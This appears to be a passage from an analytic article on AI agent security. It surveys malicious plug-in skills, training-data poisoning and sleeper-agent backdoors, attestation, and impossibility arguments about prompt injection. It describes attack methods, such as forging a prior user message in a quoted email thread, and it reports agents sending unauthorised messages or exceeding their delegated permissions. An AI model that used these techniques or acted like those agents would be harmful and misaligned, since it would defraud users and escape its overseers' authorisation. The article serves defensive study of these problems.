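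Marketplaces scan the skills they list, but some malicious ones still get through. *MalSkills* (2026), which describes another detector, reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that had scanning. Running several scanners often gives conflicting results. When Koc and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills, 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal, which searches for known malware, flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review judged malicious. SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged 14 of them.

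A sandbox limits which files, servers and system functions a program can use. If a sandboxed payment plug-in can contact only the bank, it can't send the user's passwords to a stranger. But it needs the bank connection to do its job, and can use that connection to pay the wrong account. A sandbox also doesn't stop the plug-in's false payment confirmation or hostile description from reaching the model, which may then misuse another tool with wider access.

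Qu and colleagues suggest running tools under observation and comparing what they do with what they declare. Guo and colleagues built their test set in a similar way, keeping a generated skill only if monitoring software recorded the harmful act. Observing a tool gives stronger evidence than reading its code, but a plug-in that waits for a payment above £100,000 before doing harm would pass most tests.

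Tool integrity also depends on what a tool's documentation says it does. A skill documented as uploading every invoice to its maker has integrity in this sense if it does just that, although a firm may not want it. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) therefore measures a skill's intent separately from the access it exposes. Even a skill that does only what its documentation says could do great damage if it had access to the whole computer and an attacker later took it over.

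### Trusting trust

Even with perfect tools, the model could be compromised. Raghavan and Schneier compare this problem to an attack that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attack has three steps:

1. Alter a compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Alter it again so that whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both alterations.
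3. Compile this version once, then restore the compiler's original source code.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but every compiler built with the altered one contains the back door. Thompson concluded that inspecting source code isn't enough, because a person also has to trust the tools that turn it into a running program.

Raghavan and Schneier argue, without giving measurements, that AI has the same problem. An attacker could plant coded instructions on web pages, wait for a developer to train a model on them, and activate the behaviour years later. They write that further training preserves these back doors, and that an AI system can't verify itself because the check relies on the same corrupted mechanism.

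The comparison is imperfect because Thompson's compiler copies its back door exactly, whereas training changes a model's weights in ways nobody fully controls, so a planted behaviour may fade. The closest parallel is the 2025 work on "subliminal learning" by Cloud, Le and colleagues. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, but only if both models started from the same base model.

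In another respect, AI models are worse off than compilers. David Wheeler showed how to detect Thompson's attack by compiling the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, using the result to compile the same source again, and comparing the final program with the suspect one. Retraining a poisoned model doesn't produce a clean copy for comparison, because the poison is in the training data and would probably affect the new model too.

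### How little poison it takes, and how long it lasts

Attackers can get text into training data cheaply. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that they could have controlled 0.01% of a large image dataset by buying $60 worth of expired web domains. The dataset consisted of links, so anyone who bought an expired domain could replace the content its links pointed to.

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple back door in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but planting the back door in it took no more poisoned documents. An attacker may therefore not need to control a fixed share of the training data. The back door only made the models write gibberish when they read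 a trigger phrase, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach an agent harmful actions such as approving fraudulent invoices.

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it helpful and safe. In 2024 Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of models' pretraining data and found that three of four planted behaviours were still measurable after this further training. The exception was a back door meant to unlock harmful answers. The attack that made models produce gibberish persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

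In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models. Training on prompts that provoked a similar planted behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers. However, the researchers had trained the behaviour in deliberately, which is much easier than planting it through web pages. In a follow-up, Anthropic found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave, though it might not work on back doors that arise differently.

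Raghavan and Schneier's claim that further training preserves back doors is therefore too general, but developers can't count on further training to remove them. The experiments also used models much smaller or older than today's best. If someone planted a trigger in an office assistant's model, it could be an ordinary phrase in an invoice footer, with nothing suspicious for a detector to flag.

### Proof that a model ran as specified

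A company that rents a model from a cloud provider may want proof that the provider ran the right one. With attested hardware, a processor runs the software in a protected area and computes a hash of it, which can also cover the model's weights. The processor signs the hash with a key built into the chip, and the customer compares the hash with the expected value. This adds little delay, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker and anyone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD servers.

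A cryptographic proof of inference doesn't depend on trusted hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short value that ties it to those weights without revealing them. It then proves that an output follows from those weights and a given input. The customer can check the proof quickly without rerunning the model, but producing it is slow. The 2024 paper "zkLLM" reports that a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took just under 15 minutes.

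Both methods support a claim of the form

*y* = *M_w*(*x*),

where *w* is the model's weights, *x* is the context and *y* is the output. Suppose *x* contains the user's request and a forged invoice, and *y* is a call that pays the forger. The claim is true, and the proof is valid. The right model read exactly that text and produced exactly that payment.

The proof doesn't show where the invoice came from or that the model's reasoning was free from manipulation. Testing for manipulation requires a second run without the misleading sentence, and the proof covers only the original run. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the hash will still match, because the poisoned weights are the ones the developer released.

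Attestation is still useful against other attacks. It can stop a provider from substituting a cheaper model, or an intruder from altering the weights or the operator's instructions after release. After an incident, it can help investigators work out which model and software produced a payment. A bank could also use it to accept requests only from approved versions of an agent.

Attestation is most informative for small programs with clear rules. A payment gate that looks up every account number in the supplier register is simple enough that anyone can read its code and see what it does. An attestation that this code ran, together with a signed copy of the register, is good evidence that the account was in the register.

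## Three arguments that complete integrity is out of reach

Every defence described so far either leaves some attack that works or stops the agent from doing some useful task. Three groups of researchers have argued that at least part of this problem is permanent, though the field is young and it might still prove temporary. One group argues that a model can't reliably identify the source of its text, another that an agent can't always distinguish true claims from false ones, and the third that checking always makes the agent slower or less capable.

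### Instructions and data in one representation

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider a model's most important decisions, such as whether to call a tool, refuse a request or write to memory. They want these decisions to depend only on what untrusted text means. Putting the text in another encoding, or adding meaningless characters, shouldn't change them. They call this property semantic-faithful control, and argue as follows:

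1. A model processes instructions and untrusted text in one shared representation, so it can't recover the origin of every piece without error.
2. Untrusted text enters the same computation that produces the model's decisions.
3. People can write the same meaning in a practically endless number of ways, and training covers only some of them.
4. Therefore nothing inside the model can guarantee semantic-faithful control.

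The claim about origin has an exact formula. Suppose a program sees one piece of the model's input, as the model represents it, and has to guess whether it came from instructions or from untrusted text. If both are equally common, even the best possible program will be wrong with probability

½(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. For tokens, it is 1 minus the sum, over all tokens, of the smaller of each token's frequencies in the two sources. TV ranges from 0, when the sources are identical and the program can only guess at random, to 1, when they have no tokens in common and the program is never wrong.

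Pant and colleagues compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages from a chat dataset. With Mistral-7B's tokeniser, the smaller frequencies added up to 0.547. TV is therefore 0.453, and the lowest possible error is ½ × 0.547, or about 27%.

That figure is for a single token without context, but a model reads whole passages, whose source is easier to identify. If every token were an independent draw from these frequencies, the error for a 50-token passage would be below 0.2%. But an attacker can choose words that resemble an operator's, which brings TV back towards 0. Many of the attacks that broke StruQ worked this way.

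Position and boundary markers also give the model clues about origin. The model's first layer receives the same numbers for "pay" wherever the word appears, so the two sources must overlap there. In later layers the numbers also reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that the sources still overlap. To support this, they measured the distance between the sources inside Llama 3.1 8B using maximum mean discrepancy, which was 0.61 at the first layer they measured, peaked at 0.91 and fell to 0.76 at the last. But this statistic can't be converted directly to TV, and two sources with no overlap could also produce 0.76. The texts also differed in style, not just origin. A better test would put the same sentence in the instructions and in the data, and check whether a program could use the model's internal state to tell the two apart.

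Even recovering the origin perfectly wouldn't provide the guarantee. Pant and colleagues accept *ASIDE*, which rotates the embeddings of data tokens, as an early example of the separation they call for. But a model trained this way still combines data with instructions in its later layers and learns from a limited number of examples.

The argument therefore rests mainly on the limits of training. The proof shows that correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on other examples, but this doesn't support its conclusion that the model fails on at least one of them. A child who has practised a hundred sums may get every other sum right. Experiments such as those of Nasr and colleagues are good evidence that current models do fail, but the theorem adds nothing to that evidence. In the paper's experiment, two small models refused all five injections. Only the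 length and wording of their replies changed, which the researchers acknowledge doesn't violate the strict form of the property.

Semantic-faithful control also differs from resistance to prompt injection. A model that obeyed every stranger's command, in any encoding, would have semantic-faithful control because its decisions would depend only on meaning. A model would lack it if it accepted an invoice in plain text but rejected the same invoice in Base64, even though no attacker would have gained anything.

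The theorem exempts systems in which something outside the model authorises tool calls. This exemption is large because it covers CaMeL, FIDES and CXI. The host software fetched the email, so it can track the text's source even if the model does not. Dongol's proof about revoking tools is an example of a guarantee from outside the model, but the agent loses the revoked tools. The exemption is weaker for a system such as Progent, where a language model that reads tool results can propose changes to the rules.

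The argument still gives a sound reason not to rely on training alone when a mistake would be serious. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which an attacker gets a computer to run data as code. Engineers needed about three decades of layered measures to contain buffer overflows, and the researchers recommend layered measures against prompt injection too, including limits on the damage an injection can do.

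A related theorem has a computer-checked proof but is narrower. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers software that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. It proves that if prompts shade gradually into one another, such software can't do all of the following: treat similar prompts similarly, leave every safe prompt unchanged, and make every prompt safe. For example, suppose a prompt is safe if its danger score is below 0.5. If the software leaves prompts that score 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave some prompt that scores exactly 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt isn't safe.

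This theorem doesn't apply to software that deletes a suspicious sentence or blocks an email, because those changes are sudden. Bhatt and colleagues also exempt output checks and human review. Their second version, for finite sets of prompts, doesn't require gradual change. In that version, software that makes every prompt safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a defect, because an invoice with a hidden command removed should have the same text as an invoice that never had one.

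### Two situations that look the same

Some attacks would work even if the model always knew where its text came from. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The agent should act only if the head really did approve it, but the email's wording is the same either way.

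They analyse such cases with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting. For example, a doctor may send a patient's test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. Each norm has five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend from sharing information to taking actions. They describe an injection as an attempt to supply a false value for one of these parameters. The table applies this analysis to the invoice.

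| Parameter | Question about the payment | False value a thief might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is asking for it? | A forged message from the supplier |
| Receiver | Who gets the money? | The thief's account, listed as the supplier's |
| Subject | Whose money or data is involved? | A claim that the bill belongs to another department |
| Information type | What kind of action is it? | A description of a new payment as a correction |
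| Transmission principle | Who has authorised it, and on what conditions? | A forged approval from the finance director |

Nissenbaum also asks whether following the norm serves the people it affects. An attacker can therefore keep all five values unchanged and argue for an exception to the norm, for example by writing that a client will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting today.

The impossibility argument runs:

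1. An agent can base its decision only on what it observes, including the results of any checks.
2. An attacker can sometimes make it observe exactly what it would observe in a legitimate case.
3. The agent must then act with the same probability in both cases.
4. Therefore it will sometimes obey an attacker, sometimes refuse a legitimate request, or both.

The proof takes one line. If the agent acts with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability *p* in the attack and 1 − *p* in the legitimate case, and

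*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

If forged and genuine invoices look identical, an agent that pays 30% of the time will pay 30% of the forgeries and refuse 70% of the genuine invoices. A cleverer model or a human clerk with the same information would do no better.

This proof is correct and closely related to the formula for recovering origin. If two sources are identical, TV is 0 and the average error is at least ½, so the two errors add up to at least 1. The limit that Fei and colleagues proved for forged records covers the cases in between. But Pant's group considers information that the host software has and the model loses. In the refund example, the host software doesn't know whether the department head approved the refund either, so moving the decision outside the model helps only if the software can check something new.

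The two errors don't have to be equally harmful. Holding a genuine invoice may only require a phone call, whereas paying a forged one may lose the firm £50,000. A firm that always holds such invoices will delay every genuine one but never pay a forged one, and it may find that acceptable.

How often identical cases occur is an open question. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say their theorem doesn't prove that a given agent will face any, but they expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

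### Experiments with email assistants

To test current defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One email in each pair claimed that someone had already authorised the assistant to reply, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Neither used the words typical of prompt injections.

Meta's detectors Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.43 and 0.59 on AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless email. Random guessing would give 0.5. The result is unsurprising, because these detectors look for injected instructions and the dataset deliberately left out the usual ones. The right response also depends on what the user asked for, which the detectors weren't given.

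The researchers then gave the emails to Llama 3.3 70B and to SecAlign, a version of that model trained to resist injections. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and SecAlign to 88.2%, though neither should have replied to any. They also replied to 49.8% and 85.1% of the neutral emails, so the false claim made little difference, and SecAlign was more likely to reply to both kinds. Both models had standing instructions to send email without asking the user whenever this seemed appropriate, which probably raised all four figures. The experiment shows that training against injected commands doesn't teach a model the limits of its task, and may make it worse at respecting them.

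The fixed emails succeeded in 0.67% of 150 scenarios, while an adaptive attacker with up to 45 attempts at each succeeded in 96.7%, often with its first email. The attacker was Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing to an assistant that ran on the same model. A judge explained each failure so that the attacker could revise its text. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user in the quoted part of an email thread. In one scenario, the assistant at first flagged a sender's claim that it had permission to reply. The attacker then moved the claim into a forged message from the user, and two revisions later the assistant accepted it and replied.

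These successes are serious, but most of them aren't cases the impossibility proof covers. A forged message from the user would be missing from the user's sent mail, so an agent that checked there could tell it from a real one. The host software could also label the whole thread as text from the sender. The assistant had no way to make such checks, and its instructions told it not to ask.

Two further experiments had no attacker. In one, a user let the agent handle a certain kind of request from a colleague, and the colleague then asked for something outside that permission. In the other, an email thread contained one task the user had authorised and one that required an unapproved message to an outsider. The table shows how often each model took the unauthorised action. "History" means the agent had already handled between one and ten permitted requests, and "boundary" means the user had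 said that outside messages needed approval.

| Model | Colleague's request, no history | Colleague's request, history | Outside message, no boundary | Outside message, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 65% | 12% |

History had little effect on how often the agents carried out permitted requests, so they hadn't just become more reluctant to act. A single sentence from the user prevented most of the unauthorised messages. Many apparent dilemmas are therefore cases where nobody has told the agent what it may do. But a stated boundary can't help when the user's rule depends on a fact the agent can't check, such as whether the department head approved a refund.

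### How far checking and asking help

When two cases look identical to an agent, a check can tell them apart only if it gives different results in each. Suppose an email from a supplier's mailbox says that the supplier has changed banks. Either this is true, or a thief has taken over the mailbox. In both cases the email's signature is valid and the firm's register lists the old account, so neither check settles the question. Calling the number on the original contract would settle it, unless the thief also controls the phone.

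The register is still useful because it reduces the number of calls. If 990 of every 1,000 invoices list the registered account, software can verify those accounts and leave ten for a person. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that an attacker can invent endless kinds of claim, while each check covers only some. A firm can respond by letting the agent act only on claims it can check. That restriction hurts honest people whose claims can't be checked, such as a client who really will leave unless someone replies today.

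Asking the user is another check that works if the user knows something the agent doesn't. A user who knows whether the department head approved the refund can resolve the case, but one who sees only the agent's summary of the email can't judge it any better than the agent can. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of 290 reports. In 80 of those, users had let the agent run everything without asking. In 31, the approval request displayed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files, and a request to run a script looks the same whether or not the script is harmful.

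People also approve actions that they have enough information to refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven.

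Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask", rather than "allow" or "never", for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 66.8% of the actions that went too far. Yan didn't assign everyone in this group at random, so the difference between the groups is less certain than the approval rates. Some approvals may have been sensible, since almost everyone was happy for the agent to call the airport about the flight. None of the actions came from an attacker, who would have tried to make them look reasonable.

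So asking the user can remove identical cases in principle, but in practice it removes fewer than the proof allows.

### Fast, smart and secure

Phone calls and approvals take time, and this is where the trilemma of Raghavan and Schneier comes in. They argue that an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security. They don't define the three or measure any trade-off between them, but their reasoning depends on four claims, each of which is open to objection:

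1. *A smart agent has to read sources that an attacker can write to.* This is true of many tasks, but the agent may need very little from those sources. The shopping agent built by Jacob and colleagues used only a few numbers from each product's reviews.
2. *Checking takes time.* Some checks are nearly instant, such as looking up an account number.
3. *AI can't do the checking, because it has the same weakness.* AI checkers do make mistakes, but they can still catch many attacks, sometimes more than people do.
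4. *Reliable systems need reliable foundations.* Engineers have built reliable machines from unreliable parts for decades, though an attacker makes this harder.

The trade-offs of existing defences partly fit the trilemma. Secure-CUA is smart and secure but slow, while agents under simple label checks or CaMeL's policies are more secure but complete fewer tasks. However, the same protection reduced the bug-fixing agent's performance but not the shopping agent's. The trade-off seems to depend on how much untrusted text the task requires the agent to understand, which is a matter of degree rather than a choice of two out of three.

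Raghavan and Schneier expect a smart and secure agent to be slow because something other than AI has to check everything. If people do the checking, the delay may not add much security. In Anthropic's study of permission requests, the automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Anthropic also examined real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review, although the users who chose each mode may have been doing different work.

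A fast AI checker can make attacks rarer, but it can't rule them out. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated reviewer with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer in response, which reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%.

The claim about foundations is the most general of the four. Raghavan and Schneier write that "we can't build reliable systems on unreliable foundations". A reader of Schneier's blog replied that hospitals and governments work fairly well even though they are made up of fallible people. The mathematician John von Neumann had stated this idea precisely in the 1950s. As *Odds Law* (2026) summarises his result, enough redundancy and error correction can make a system as reliable as desired, provided that its parts are more reliable than some threshold.

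Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and three copies vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

More copies reduce this further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used such voting to complete a million steps without a mistake.

Voting depends on assumptions that an attacker can break. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists them: the errors must be independent, each copy must be right more than half the time, and the copies mustn't all tend to make the same mistake. If all three copies read the same forged email, they may all be wrong together, and the error rate stays at 10%. If the attacker finds a text that fools each copy 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate from 60% to 64.8%, even when the errors are independent.

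Voting works well against random errors but poorly against an attack that every voter reads, even when the voters are different models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails written to fool Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on three models from other developers. The emails succeeded between 63.3% and 92.6% of the time.

A system can also be more reliable than its model if a small, dependable program limits what the model can do. For example, a payment gate that accepts only registered accounts barely slows the agent and works with a model of any ability, so the firm doesn't have to choose between fast, smart and secure for this one property. But the firm does have to choose when an agent judges the quality of a stranger's research paper, because no simple program can check the answer.
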